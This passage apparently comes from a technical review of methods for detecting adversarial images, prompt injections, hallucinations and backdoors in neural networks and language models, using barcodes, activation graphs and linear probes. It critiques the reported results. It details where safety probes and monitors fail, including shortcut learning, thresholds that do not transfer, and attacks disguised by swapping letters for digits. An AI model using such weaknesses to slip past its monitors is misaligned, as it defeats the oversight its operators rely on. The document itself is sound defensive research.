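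The researchers also propose finding informative layers without labels, by choosing those where the total length of the 1-bars varies most across all prompts. This ranking of layers correlated with the gap between the classes at 0.78 in Mistral, 0.93 in Llama 3 8B and 0.50 in Phi-3-mini. Part of this correlation is automatic, because a difference between the class averages adds to the variance. If a share *p* of the prompts are attacks and the averages differ by δ, the difference adds *p*(1 − *p*)δ². That is 0.25δ² with equal classes, but about 0.001δ² with one attack in 1,000 prompts. The method would therefore have a much weaker signal in real traffic, where attacks are rare.

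### Image batches with a growing share of attacks

Vu, Zollicoffer and colleagues studied mixed batches in *Topological Signatures of Adversaries in Multimodal Alignments* (ICML 2025), but with perturbed images instead of prompts. They worked with CLIP and BLIP, two families of models that map images and texts into one shared space. Such a model can classify an image by finding the label text whose vector is closest to the image's vector. An attack changes the pixels slightly so that a wrong label is closest.

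The study compares the barcode of a batch of images with the barcode of the label texts, using two scores that it calls losses. The first is the total persistence loss. For each kind of bar it computes

*P* = Σ (death − birth)^α

and then adds up the differences |*P*(images) − *P*(labels)| over the kinds of bar. With α = 1, the two squares from the last section (sides 1 and 1.5) differ by 1.5 in their 0-bars and 0.21 in their 1-bars, so the loss between them is 1.71.

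The second loss uses the multi-scale kernel, which treats each bar as the point (birth, death) in a plane. For every bar *p* in one barcode and *q* in the other, it adds

exp(−|*p* − *q*|² / 8σ) − exp(−|*p* − *q̄*|² / 8σ)

where *q̄* is *q* with birth and death swapped, and then divides the sum by 8πσ. A very short bar is close to its own mirror image, so the two terms nearly cancel and the bar hardly counts. Although Vu and colleagues call the result a loss, it measures similarity, and two identical barcodes don't score zero.

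Both losses are meant to capture the alignment between images and texts, but a barcode is computed only from distances within one cloud. Rotating all the image vectors together could point every image at the wrong label without changing either loss. An attack on images does not change the label texts, so the losses change only because the shape of the image cloud does.

The experiments used 10,000 test images from each of several collections, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Vu and colleagues kept only the attacks that changed the predicted label, then replaced a growing share of the clean images with their attacked versions. In the main results, the attacks could change each pixel by at most 4 of its 255 brightness levels. The table gives the researchers' counts of how each loss changed across 65 combinations of model, image collection and attack.

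| Loss | Models and images | Rises steadily | Falls steadily | Irregular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total persistence | CLIP, CIFAR-10 | 23 | 0 | 2 |
| Total persistence | CLIP, ImageNet | 23 | 0 | 2 |
| Total persistence | BLIP, ImageNet | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Multi-scale kernel | CLIP, CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| Multi-scale kernel | CLIP, ImageNet | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Multi-scale kernel | BLIP, ImageNet | 12 | 1 | 2 |

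Total persistence rose in 58 of the 65 cases, and five of the seven exceptions involved FGSM, a simple one-step attack. Vu and colleagues suggest that FGSM images form new clusters of their own. A half-and-half mixture would then have up to twice as many clusters as a pure batch, so total persistence would peak in the middle. The kernel loss usually changed steadily too, but whether it rose or fell depended on the model and the images, so a defender would have to learn the direction for each system. Vu and colleagues also inserted adversarial texts instead of images in three CLIP models, and both losses again changed steadily.

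The proposed explanation for the rise is that attacks scatter the images. An attack only has to make the wrong label win, so it doesn't have to place the image among real images of that class. To test this, the researchers simulated clusters of 500 and 1,000 points around the corners of a ten-dimensional simplex, the generalisation of a triangle. Looser clusters had longer spanning trees, and therefore longer 0-bars. In a version of this model fitted to one class of CIFAR-10 images, clean outputs were the most concentrated.

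Fay and colleagues found the same later merging of clusters in language models, and in both studies it reflects greater spread. The studies differ on loops. Vu and colleagues found that loops and cavities helped much less than clusters. In their simulations, a large loop appears at the same scale however loose the clusters are, so that scale can't be used to distinguish loose clusters from tight ones.

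### Gradients in a two-sample test

To detect attacks, Vu and colleagues use a two-sample test, which decides whether a new batch comes from the same distribution as a clean one. Theirs measures the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Given a function that scores the similarity of two images, the squared discrepancy is

average similarity within the clean batch + average similarity within the new batch − 2 × average similarity between them

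If all three averages are 0.8, the result is zero. If only the average similarity between the batches falls to 0.6, the result is 0.4. The test flags a batch when the result exceeds a threshold, which is set to allow false alarms on 5% of clean batches. The test's power is the share of adversarial batches it flags.

The test needs a description of each image, but a topological loss belongs to a whole batch. The study bridges this gap with gradients, which measure how the loss would change if one image's vector moved slightly. For the 0-bars with α = 1, the gradient is easy to picture. Moving a point directly away from its neighbour in the spanning tree lengthens that edge by the same amount, so (apart from an overall sign) the gradient is a sum of arrows of length 1, one pointing away from each neighbour. The new similarity function is then

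[(1 − *c*) × similarity of gradients + *c*] × similarity of image vectors

where *c* is a number between 0 and 1.

Strictly, the test requires independent descriptions, so each image's barcode should be computed separately, from that image and a held-out set of clean images. That would take too long, so the researchers process the whole batch together. They argue that the error is acceptable when the held-out set is much larger than the batch. The held-out set has 1,000 images for the CIFAR collections and 3,000 for ImageNet, and the batches have 50 and 100.

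The main baseline is SAMMD, an earlier MMD test that uses features from the attacked classifier. SAMMD already detects every adversarial batch of 500, so Vu and colleagues used smaller batches to leave room for improvement. On CIFAR-10, SAMMD and both topological versions still had almost 100% power against many attacks. On ImageNet, the total persistence version did best, and the kernel version performed about as well as the existing tests. The table shows how much total persistence improved on plain SAMMD against the PGD attack, for two limits on the change to each pixel.

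| Model | Gain with changes up to 1/255 | Gain with changes up to 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 3.6% | 14.3% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 8.6% | 8.2% |
| BLIP ViT-B/14 | 1.5% | 0% |
| BLIP ViT-B/129 | 16.7% | 0% |

The two zeros are cases where both tests already had 100% power. The smaller gains could be noise, because each power estimate comes from 100 trials, so its standard error can be as high as five percentage points. It is also unclear whether the percentages are averages over several runs or relative gains. They must be one or the other, because a difference between two rates from 100 trials would be a whole number. For example, if SAMMD detected 70 batches and the new test detected 80, the relative gain would be 14.3%.

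The gains may not come entirely from the topology either. SAMMD multiplies a similarity of classifier features by a similarity of raw pixels. The new test adds the gradients but also drops the pixel similarity, which small perturbations hardly change. Running the new test with *c* = 1, which switches off only the gradients, would show how much the barcodes contribute.

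## Barcodes and graphs of a single input

A barcode needs many points, but an image classifier produces only one activation vector per layer for each image. The batch methods in the last section pool thousands of inputs to get enough points. An alternative that works on a single input is to build a graph of the computation, with neurons or tokens as nodes and the connections between them as weighted edges. One forward pass (a single run of the network on one input) gives thousands of edges, enough for a barcode. It is harder to establish whether the barcode adds anything to the edge weights it is computed from.

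### The network as a graph of neurons

Gebhart and Schrater (2017), in *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology*, gave the connection from neuron *u* to neuron *v* the weight

edge weight = |activation of *u* × learned weight from *u* to *v*|

If *u* outputs 3 and the learned weight is −0.5, the edge weight is 1.5. Because of the absolute value, a suppressing signal counts as much as an exciting one of the same size. The learned weights stay the same after training, so the graphs of two inputs differ only because their activations do.

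A heavy edge means a close connection, so the method adds edges from heaviest to lightest. As in a point cloud, clusters merge at the edges of a spanning tree, but here it is the heaviest tree instead of the shortest. If each layer connects only to the next, no three neurons form a triangle, so loops are never filled and their bars never end. Gebhart and Schrater found that loops helped little and used only the 0-bars.

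Their classifier was a small MNIST network with one convolutional layer and two fully connected layers. They kept the heaviest 1% of edges in each layer, computed the barcode, and selected the bars longer than a threshold λ. They then traced those bars back to the subgraph of neurons and connections that had produced them. Their best detector counted the edges in this subgraph and flagged an image if the count was far higher than usual for clean images.

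They tested the detector on 450 C&W images and 450 clean ones. For attacks that stop as soon as they succeed (κ = 0), it caught 440 and flagged 18 clean images, a false positive rate of 4%. For high-confidence attacks (κ = 20), it caught all 450 and flagged 14 clean images. These are the best results from several settings, both with λ = 0.1. At the two smaller values of λ they tried for κ = 0, the detector missed over a third of the attacks, and the paper notes that the difference in edge counts appears only near 0.1. A defender without examples of the attack would have no obvious way to find that value. Each set of 450 attacks came from just 50 original images, each pushed towards nine wrong digits, so the test covers less variety than 450 separate images would.

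Another of their detectors found the digit whose typical neurons the subgraph most resembled, and flagged the image if that digit differed from the classifier's answer. This could work because an attacked 7 might still activate some of the neurons typical of 7s. But even the detector's best setting for κ = 0 flagged 23% of clean images.

A 2019 follow-up, *Adversarial Examples Target Topological Holes in Deep Networks*, computed a barcode for the whole graph, rebuilt a subgraph from selected bars and analysed that subgraph, for instance through the eigenvalues of a matrix describing its connections. This account comes from *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks* (Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob, 2022), which adds that heavy computation limited the experiments to networks of three or four layers.

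### Connections that training barely changed

Goibert and colleagues reduced the cost by choosing the edges in advance, with a hypothesis about which ones matter. Researchers can often delete most of a trained network's connections without losing accuracy, so clean images probably depend on a small set of well-trained connections. Attacks, on this view, send more of their signal through the rest. The method therefore keeps the edges for which

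|final weight| − |initial weight|

is smallest. It uses the same edges for every image, between 2.5% and 30% of those in the chosen layers, depending on the network.

The detector compares the 0-bars of a new image with those of clean images, using a one-class support vector machine trained only on clean images. Goibert and colleagues tested it on two small networks, for MNIST and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing), and two larger ones, for SVHN and CIFAR-10. The attacks were PGD, C&W and Boundary, which needs only the classifier's decisions. The barcode detector beat LID and Mahalanobis distance everywhere except on CIFAR-10, where the results were similar. The table shows the AUROC for a weak PGD attack on SVHN.

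| Detector | Trained on clean images only | Trained with attacked images too |
|---|---|---|
| Barcode of little-trained edges | 0.873 | 0.884 |
| LID | 0.776 | 0.835 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.712 | 0.772 |

The barcode's advantage is largest when the detector is fitted without examples of attacks, which is the more realistic case. Mahalanobis distance looks much weaker here than in the original tests by Lee and colleagues, partly because those attacks were stronger. According to Goibert and colleagues, the earlier code applied its strength setting at every step of PGD, so the total change to the image was far larger than the setting.

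On CIFAR-100, the barcode detector beat LID against PGD, but both performed close to chance against C&W and Boundary, even though Goibert and colleagues adapted the barcode detector's settings to each attack. They used a pretrained network whose initial weights they didn't have, so they had to select edges by their final weights alone.

The hypothesis about little-trained connections has some support. On CIFAR-10, a barcode of those connections detected attacks better than a barcode of well-trained ones. Clean images may still use the little-trained connections too.

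### Barcode against edge weights

The same study directly tests what the barcode adds. Its Raw Graph baseline gives a support vector machine the list of edge weights without computing a barcode. This baseline performed comparably to LID and Mahalanobis distance on the two small networks, but it worked well only for simple models or attacks. The barcode performed much better overall, so it seems to extract information that is hard to detect in the raw list.

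The barcode's advantage may not come from topology. A raw list has one entry for every edge, so comparing two lists adds up a huge number of small, irrelevant differences. The barcode keeps only the edges where clusters begin or merge, and discards which neurons they belong to. A histogram of edge weights would also condense the list and discard the neurons, so it would be a better baseline. Goibert and colleagues also chose the share of edges that suited the barcode and reused it for Raw Graph, which may have put Raw Graph at a disadvantage.

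On the two small networks, counting the bars worked as well as using the full barcode. A cluster is born when an edge appears between two neurons that each have no edges yet, so (leaving out bars of length zero) there is one bar for each edge that is the heaviest at both of its ends. A program can count those edges without computing homology. On CIFAR-10 the count did worse than the full barcode, so the information in the bar lengths helps there.

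### Graphs without barcodes

Two detectors from 2026 still use graphs but not persistent homology. *NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, 2026) records a graph for each input, whose nodes are neurons or channels (the feature maps in a convolutional layer). Each node stores the mean, size and sparsity of its activation, and each edge stores the learned weight. A graph neural network then classifies the whole graph by repeatedly updating each node with information from its neighbours and then averaging over all nodes.

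The main tests used a CIFAR-10 classifier and six fixed attacks. Three are white-box attacks, which use the classifier's gradients, and three are black-box. The table shows the detector's results when it trained on the attack it was tested on, and its accuracy when it trained only on attacks of the other type.

| Attack | Type | Accuracy, same attack | Caught at 1% false positives | Accuracy, trained on other type |
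|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | White-box | 96.8% | 91.0% | 100% |
| PGD | White-box | 97.8% | 90.5% | 96.7% |
| APGD | White-box | 97.5% | 89.0% | 100% |
| Square | Black-box | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| SPSA | Black-box | 98.5% | 97.0% | 98.3% |
| SIA | Black-box | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.3% |

The last column is the most interesting, because the image detectors based on LID often failed when the attack changed. But its results rest on very little data. All its percentages are consistent with a test set of 30 clean and 30 attacked images, where one mistake lowers the score by 1.7 points. The same-attack tests had 200 of each.

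The attacks were also very strong, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range, or about 76 of 255 levels, compared with 4 in the main tests of Vu and colleagues. Changes that large are visible, and a detector that used only the pixels might also do well. Ben Hmida and colleagues describe the limit as a stress test, but large changes should make detection easier. A control with equally strong random noise, like the one Ma and colleagues used for LID, would show whether the detector responds to attacks or to any large change.

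NeuroTrace also outperformed CIGA, an earlier graph detector, on all six attacks, with detection rates of 98.3% to 99.8% compared with CIGA's 90% to 99.5%. But NeuroTrace trains on labelled attacks, while CIGA learns only from clean inputs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a better graph.

The experiments don't establish that the graph helps detection. Ben Hmida and colleagues give graph sizes for three of the CIFAR-10 attacks. The graphs averaged 2,330 nodes for all three, and the average number of edges differed by less than 0.2%. If the connections hardly vary, most of the signal is probably in the activation statistics stored at the nodes, which an ordinary classifier could use directly. They list this kind of ablation, and a comparison with detectors that use no graph, as future work. These tests would be worth doing because each graph from the CIFAR-10 classifier took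 16 to 21 seconds to extract and 5.3 megabytes to store.

*GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) uses a graph with only four nodes, each a vector of 128 numbers that summarises one stage of an image classifier. The edge between two nodes depends on the cosine similarity of their vectors. The method learns a small correction that makes a replacement classifier's nodes resemble the original's, so that the owner can reuse a trained detector. The paper reports test results only for detector-aware attacks, so it has no fixed-attack detection rate to compare with NeuroTrace's.

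GraphRectify doesn't show how much the graph helps either, because every version that Vashagh and Razavi-Far compare contains it. Of the 273 numbers the final classifier receives, 256 summarise the nodes after they have exchanged information, only 16 are edge weights, and one measures how much connected nodes differ. An easy way to test the graph's value would be to give the four original vectors to a classifier of similar size.

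### From attention to a barcode

In a language model, attention provides a more natural graph, with tokens as nodes. At each attention step, a token divides a total weight of 1 among itself and the tokens before it, and these weights determine how much information it takes from each. A layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. Here is a possible set of weights for one head and three tokens:

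| | To token 1 | To token 2 | To token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From token 1 | 1 | – | – |
| From token 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | – |
| From token 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

To get a barcode, we define the distance between two tokens as 1 minus the attention between them. Tokens 1 and 2 are then 0.4 apart, tokens 2 and 3 are 0.5 apart, and tokens 1 and 3 are 0.7 apart.

| Scale | New edge | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
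| 0 | None | 3 |
| 0.4 | Tokens 1 and 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | Tokens 2 and 3 | 1 |
| 0.7 | Tokens 1 and 3 | 1 |

The barcode has 0-bars that end at 0.4 and 0.5, and one that never ends. The edge at 0.7 completes a triangle. If the method fills triangles, as the Vietoris–Rips complex does, no loop appears. If it treats the tokens as a plain graph, a loop starts at 0.7 and never ends.

If token 3 puts 0.8 of its attention on itself and 0.1 on each of the others, the second bar grows from 0.5 to 0.9, which shows that one token has become isolated. But if token 3 instead swaps its attention to tokens 1 and 2, giving 0.5 to token 1 and 0.3 to token 2, the barcode doesn't change. This is a serious limitation for detecting prompt injections, because a barcode of the unlabelled graph could miss a switch in the model's attention from the user's request to the attacker's.

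### Hallucinations as a test case

Two recent detectors use attention graphs to find hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements in a model's output. Their results show that the attention graph of a single text can carry a usable signal. The results don't establish that the same method would catch a jailbreak, because no attacker is involved.

Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTD*, look for generated code that fails to solve the problem in the prompt. They avoid the labelling problem by joining all the prompt tokens from the start and measuring how far the generated tokens are from them. If tokens 1 and 2 in the example are the prompt and token 3 is generated code, the only finite bar is 0.5 long in the original case and 0.9 in the isolated one. For every head, the detector computes the total bar length, a similar total for loops, and the average attention from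 tokens to themselves. A classifier built from decision trees combines these features. The same approach might suit prompt injection, with the user's request in place of the prompt and the retrieved text in place of the code.

The table gives AUROCs for code written by DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B on three sets of programming problems. LapEigvals describes the attention graph by eigenvalues instead of bars.

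| Detector | HumanEval | MBPP | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the code | 0.585 | 0.554 | 0.547 |
| LapEigvals | 0.817 | 0.776 | 0.646 |
| CodeTD | 0.864 | 0.812 | 0.692 |

Solutions to the same problem never appeared in both training and test data, and length alone is a poor predictor, so the signal looks real. Most of it is available without topology, since CodeTD beats LapEigvals by only four or five points. An even simpler baseline would be each generated token's strongest attention to an earlier token. Linking each generated token to that earlier token connects all the code to the prompt, so the total length of the 0-bars can't exceed the total length of those links and may often be close to it.

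The explanation is less convincing than the detection. Voronkova and colleagues first state that a high score means the code is poorly connected to the prompt, then say the same of a low score. The classifier works either way because it learns the direction of the score from labelled examples.

In *HalluZig*, Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey (2026) follow loops from layer to layer. They average the heads in each layer and keep only the strongest attention weights as edges. Ordinary persistent homology only allows edges to be added, so they use zigzag persistence, which also allows edges to be removed. Between each pair of consecutive layers, they insert a graph with the edges of both. The bar for a loop then shows how many layers the loop survives, instead of the range of attention weights over which it exists.

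On generated encyclopedia-style texts, HalluZig had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.83 for three models. LLM-Check, a simpler attention score, had 0.68 to 0.72 but, unlike HalluZig, needs no labelled examples. At a 5% false positive rate, HalluZig detected only 27% to 46% of hallucinations, and these figures come from the best of several runs. With Llama 3.1 8B, HalluZig scored much higher than LapEigvals on TruthfulQA (0.733 against 0.589) and slightly lower on NQ-Open, another set of questions (0.730 against 0.748).

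Samaga and colleagues also computed barcodes for each layer separately, and the F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, fell by about 13 points. That makes sense, because a single layer's loop count contains little information. In any graph,

number of loops = edges − nodes + clusters

and keeping a fixed percentage of attention weights makes the number of edges depend mainly on the length of the text. The change between layers is more informative, but part of it is simply how many edges one layer shares with the next. Measuring that overlap directly would show how much the zigzag calculation adds.

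### Testing the network instead of the input

Topological backdoor detection classifies whole networks rather than single inputs. *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks* (2021) extracts topological features from a trained network to decide whether someone has planted a backdoor in it. A defender would normally want this result before using the network.

The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a large programme called TrojAI on this problem. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main strategies, neither of which requires a suspicious input. Weight analysis searches the network's parameters for statistical anomalies. It is fast but less effective on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards to find a pattern that sets off the backdoor. It takes much more computation but was arguably the most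 successful approach in the programme's competitions.

A network can fail such a test even if nobody has tampered with it. Reese and colleagues found that models often learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which an attacker can exploit much like a planted trigger. Even when a network does contain a backdoor, almost all of its inputs may be harmless, and the test result doesn't identify the ones that carry the trigger. Fay and colleagues' backdoor experiment counts as an input test because it compared prompts inside models already known to have a backdoor.

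## Linear probes on the same activations

Many of the detectors described so far compute a geometric summary of the activations, such as a dimension profile or a barcode, and fit a logistic regression to it. A linear probe fits the regression to the activations directly. To be worth computing, a geometric summary should detect attacks that a linear probe misses.

### Training and running a probe

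Logistic regression adds an offset *b* to the weighted sum of an activation *x*, with weights *w*, and converts the resulting score to a probability that the input is adversarial:

*s* = *w* · *x* + *b*

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the sum of −ln(probability given to the correct label) over a set of labelled examples. A score of 2 adds 0.13 to this sum if the input is an attack, and 2.13 if it is harmless.

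*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) describes a typical method. The training set is the 450 prompts of XSTest, which pairs harmless questions with harmful ones that use the same alarming words. The method averages the activations of a prompt's last eight tokens at one layer, rescales each dimension to the same mean and variance, and fits the regression with a penalty on large weights.

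The penalty matters because the probe has thousands of weights and only 450 examples. With more weights than examples, a linear classifier can nearly always fit any labels, even random ones, so perfect accuracy on the training prompts is uninformative, and how informative a good test score is depends on the test prompts.

Running a linear probe adds almost no computation because the model already computes the activations. The probe needs about 8,000 additions and multiplications per token for an activation of 4,096 numbers. A model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 16 billion to process the same token, about two million times as many.

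*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses this saving. A probe screens every exchange between user and model and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language-model classifier. The system averages the probe's scores over a sliding window of tokens to stop one odd token from flagging a whole exchange. On production traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. It needed less than a fortieth of the computation used by an earlier design that ran a language-model classifier on everything, and about an eighth of the computation used by a two-stage design without probes.

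A probe can also keep working on models derived from the one it was trained on. Tsatsos applied probes from four base models, unchanged, to the chat and reasoning models built from them. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Some of the rotation was probably in directions that the probe ignores. A method that measures distance to stored reference activations might become outdated sooner, since movement in any direction can change the distance.

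### TaskTracker

The prompts behind Fay and colleagues' barcodes come from a project that also built a detector. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, designed TaskTracker to detect indirect prompt injections by comparing the model's state before and after it reads retrieved text. The detector has three steps:

1. Record the last token's activation when the model has read only the user's request.
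2. Record it again when the model has read the request and the retrieved text.
3. Subtract the first activation from the second, and give the difference to a logistic regression.

The subtraction removes much of what is specific to the user's request, so the probe can concentrate on what the retrieved text changed.

Abdelnabi and colleagues trained the probe to tell untouched encyclopedia paragraphs from ones into which they had inserted instructions. They used only harmless instructions for training, such as trivia questions, then tested the probe on inserted jailbreaks, malicious requests and coding tasks. At the best layer, AUROC was at least 0.994 on all six models, which had 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. At the first layer, it was 0.62 to 0.83.

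A probe could reach such scores by reacting to any question in the text. To test this, the researchers compared injected questions with the same questions phrased as ordinary prose ("you may be wondering…"). On Phi-3-mini, AUROC fell to about 0.6 in the two earliest layers tested but stayed at 0.989 or above in the three deeper ones. In those deeper layers, the probe can therefore distinguish an instruction from a mention, at least when the wording differs this clearly.

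A private collection of about 13,000 examples was harder. It included documents of over 10,000 tokens, several languages and very subtle injections. The probe's AUROC on Phi-3-medium fell to 0.934, below the 0.959 of a commercial classifier trained on similar data. After retraining on such data, the probe reached 0.989.

TaskTracker detects whether an injection is present, not whether it works. Its learned-distance version gave similar scores whether or not the model carried out the injected task. This is reasonable for a security filter, because retrieved text shouldn't contain instructions to the model.

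### Probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes use activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The main difficulty was prompt length, since the researchers wanted to train only on short prompts but some test prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

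The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score +10 each, and every other token in the prompt scores −1. The average is 4.5 in a 200-token prompt, which the probe flags, but almost −1 in a 900,000-token prompt, so the probe misses the request.

Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem but creates another, because a harmless prompt with 900,000 tokens has 900,000 chances to produce one high score by accident. The researchers tried several designs between these extremes:

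- An attention probe learns how much weight each token should get, but the weights must sum to 1, so a million other tokens can still dilute the signal.
- A MultiMax probe has several scoring heads and adds up the highest score from each.
- A rolling attention probe computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest window.

All three first pass each activation through a small neural network, so they are no longer linear. The table compares them with two linear probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier. The last column combines errors on all the test sets, with a false alarm on ordinary traffic weighted ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

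| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.2% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 8.6% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 3.5% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 5.4% |
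| Rolling attention | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.0% |

The two linear rows are the most informative about geometry. A linear probe misses 99% of long attacks when it averages its scores, but 2% when it takes their highest moving average. The activations therefore contain a signal that a linear test can detect, and plain averaging removes it. The moving-average probe also falsely flags 14% of ordinary long prompts, compared with 1% for the rolling attention probe.

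Kramár and colleagues report a weighted error of 2.5% for one of their probes, against 2.0% for Flash and 2.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These error rates don't support their claim that the probe outperforms all the language models they tested. Flash also missed 14% of attacks that unfold over several turns, while the rolling attention probe missed 26%.

The main argument for probes is that they cost over 10,000 times less than the language-model classifiers. The best arrangement combines the two, using Flash only when the probe's output is uncertain. This had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars overlap. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, with a weighted error of 2.4%, but made training 22 times as expensive.

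### Why a linear test can be enough

A weighted sum works well if the two classes differ along a few consistent directions. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this for prompt injection in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* by changing the model's activations. They gave Qwen3-4B the role of a customer-service agent and told it to ignore that role. When the model complied, they reran the prompt and replaced the last token's activation at layer 24 with the average from runs in which the model had resisted. This stopped 90.5% of the successful attacks.

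They then made only part of the replacement, along the main axes of variation among these activations. Each activation has 2,560 numbers, but a few directions carried most of the effect:

| Directions replaced | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% |
| 2 | 45.2% |
| 4 | 63.1% |
| 8 | 81.0% |
| 16 | 89.3% |
| All 2,560 | 90.5% |

In a slightly different version of the experiment, eight of these directions stopped 85.7% of attacks, compared with 38.1% for eight random directions, so the choice of directions matters.

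Linear probes have an advantage over Mahalanobis distance when an attack changes activations in only a few directions among thousands, because Mahalanobis distance can miss such a shift even when it is large. For example, suppose the activations are Gaussian and an attack shifts them by two standard deviations in each of eight directions out of 2,560. Mahalanobis distance then has an AUROC of only about 0.62, while a probe trained on the combined direction separates the classes almost perfectly.

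The experiment concerns whether the model complies with an injection, not whether one is present. Presence was easier to read, and a probe detected it with at least 80% accuracy at every layer. The compliance result also depends on the prompts. Replacing the full activation stopped only about 12% of attacks on two public collections with more varied phrasing, but 66% to 70% on two more uniform ones.

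Wen and colleagues also trained linear detectors at three layers and tested them against harmless questions that contain words typical of injections. AUROC was 0.888 at layer 1, 0.993 at layer 24 and 0.892 at layer 36. When they disguised attacks by replacing letters with digits, the layer-1 detector caught 13% and the other two caught all of them. They take this to confirm that the best layer for changing the model's behaviour is also the best for detection. This is only partly convincing, because replacing activations at layer 36 stopped 88% of attacks, almost as many as at layer 24, yet the AUROC at layer 36 was hardly better than at layer 1.

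### Shortcuts in the training data

A linear probe uses whatever direction separates its training examples, and that direction may have little to do with harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on harmless instructions from Alpaca and harmful prompts from one other collection. On held-out prompts from the same two sources, accuracy was above 98% for all seven models. The paper reports that accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on new collections. In its detailed results, accuracy fell by 4 to 21 points on the harmless prompts of Dolly and by 56 to 99 points on the harmful prompts of HarmBench and AdvBench; one probe caught none of the HarmBench prompts.

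In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's ordinary prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones, which a misplaced threshold alone can't explain. The probes may have learned to tell questions from commands. One of the harmful training sets consists of questions, whereas Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of commands.

Further tests support this kind of explanation. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o make harmful prompts harmless while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions as harmful. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless versions, the probes classified 83% to 100% correctly. A simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original test, with 84% to 100% accuracy.

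They conclude that the weakness is inherent to probing, partly because a small neural network trained on the same activations failed in the same way. That result is at least as much evidence of a problem with the training data, which gave every classifier the same shortcut. XSTest removes part of that shortcut by using alarming words in both classes. On XSTest, Tsatsos's probes beat a text-only classifier, with AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93 against 0.73.

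The probes' lead over the text classifier shrank on OR-Bench, where the probes had AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.84 and the classifier had 0.64. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, and 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

Thresholds also transferred poorly between datasets. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's harmful prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* found the opposite error with its mid-layer probe. A threshold set to block 1% of a general collection of instructions blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in the paper's benchmark.

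Nearest-neighbour detectors need the same recalibration. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) scores an input by the share of malicious examples among its nearest neighbours, averaged over a range of layers. On a new model, Gemma-4-E2B, adjusting only the threshold raised the detector's F1 score from 0.68 to 0.98 for images and from 0.62 to 0.79 for text.

### Passing the test without the model

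Prompt-injection probes for agents (models that use tools such as email or a file system over many steps) can also rely on a shortcut. In the standard test, the positive examples are moments when the agent has just read an injection, and the negative examples are other moments in the same attacked runs. A probe can therefore separate the two groups by when they occur or how much text the agent has just read, without detecting the injection itself.

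In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) trained a classifier to detect prompt injections without using the model's activations. Its only inputs were seven numbers, four for the position in the conversation and three for text lengths. Its AUROC was 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test, close to the probes' 0.97 to 1.00.

They then built fairer negatives from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated applications such as banking and email. A "clean twin" is the same moment of the same task without the injection. A "look-alike" has the injection's formatting but contains a harmless notice. They added both to the training data, along with ordinary moments from attack-free runs and some injections without special formatting. The table gives medians over six models, for applications the probe saw in training and for new ones.

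| Cases flagged | Standard probe, seen apps | Matched training, seen apps | Standard probe, new apps | Matched training, new apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alikes | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions to a person | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attacks without formatting | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |
| Attacks that fooled the agent | 79% | 95% | 80% | 82% |

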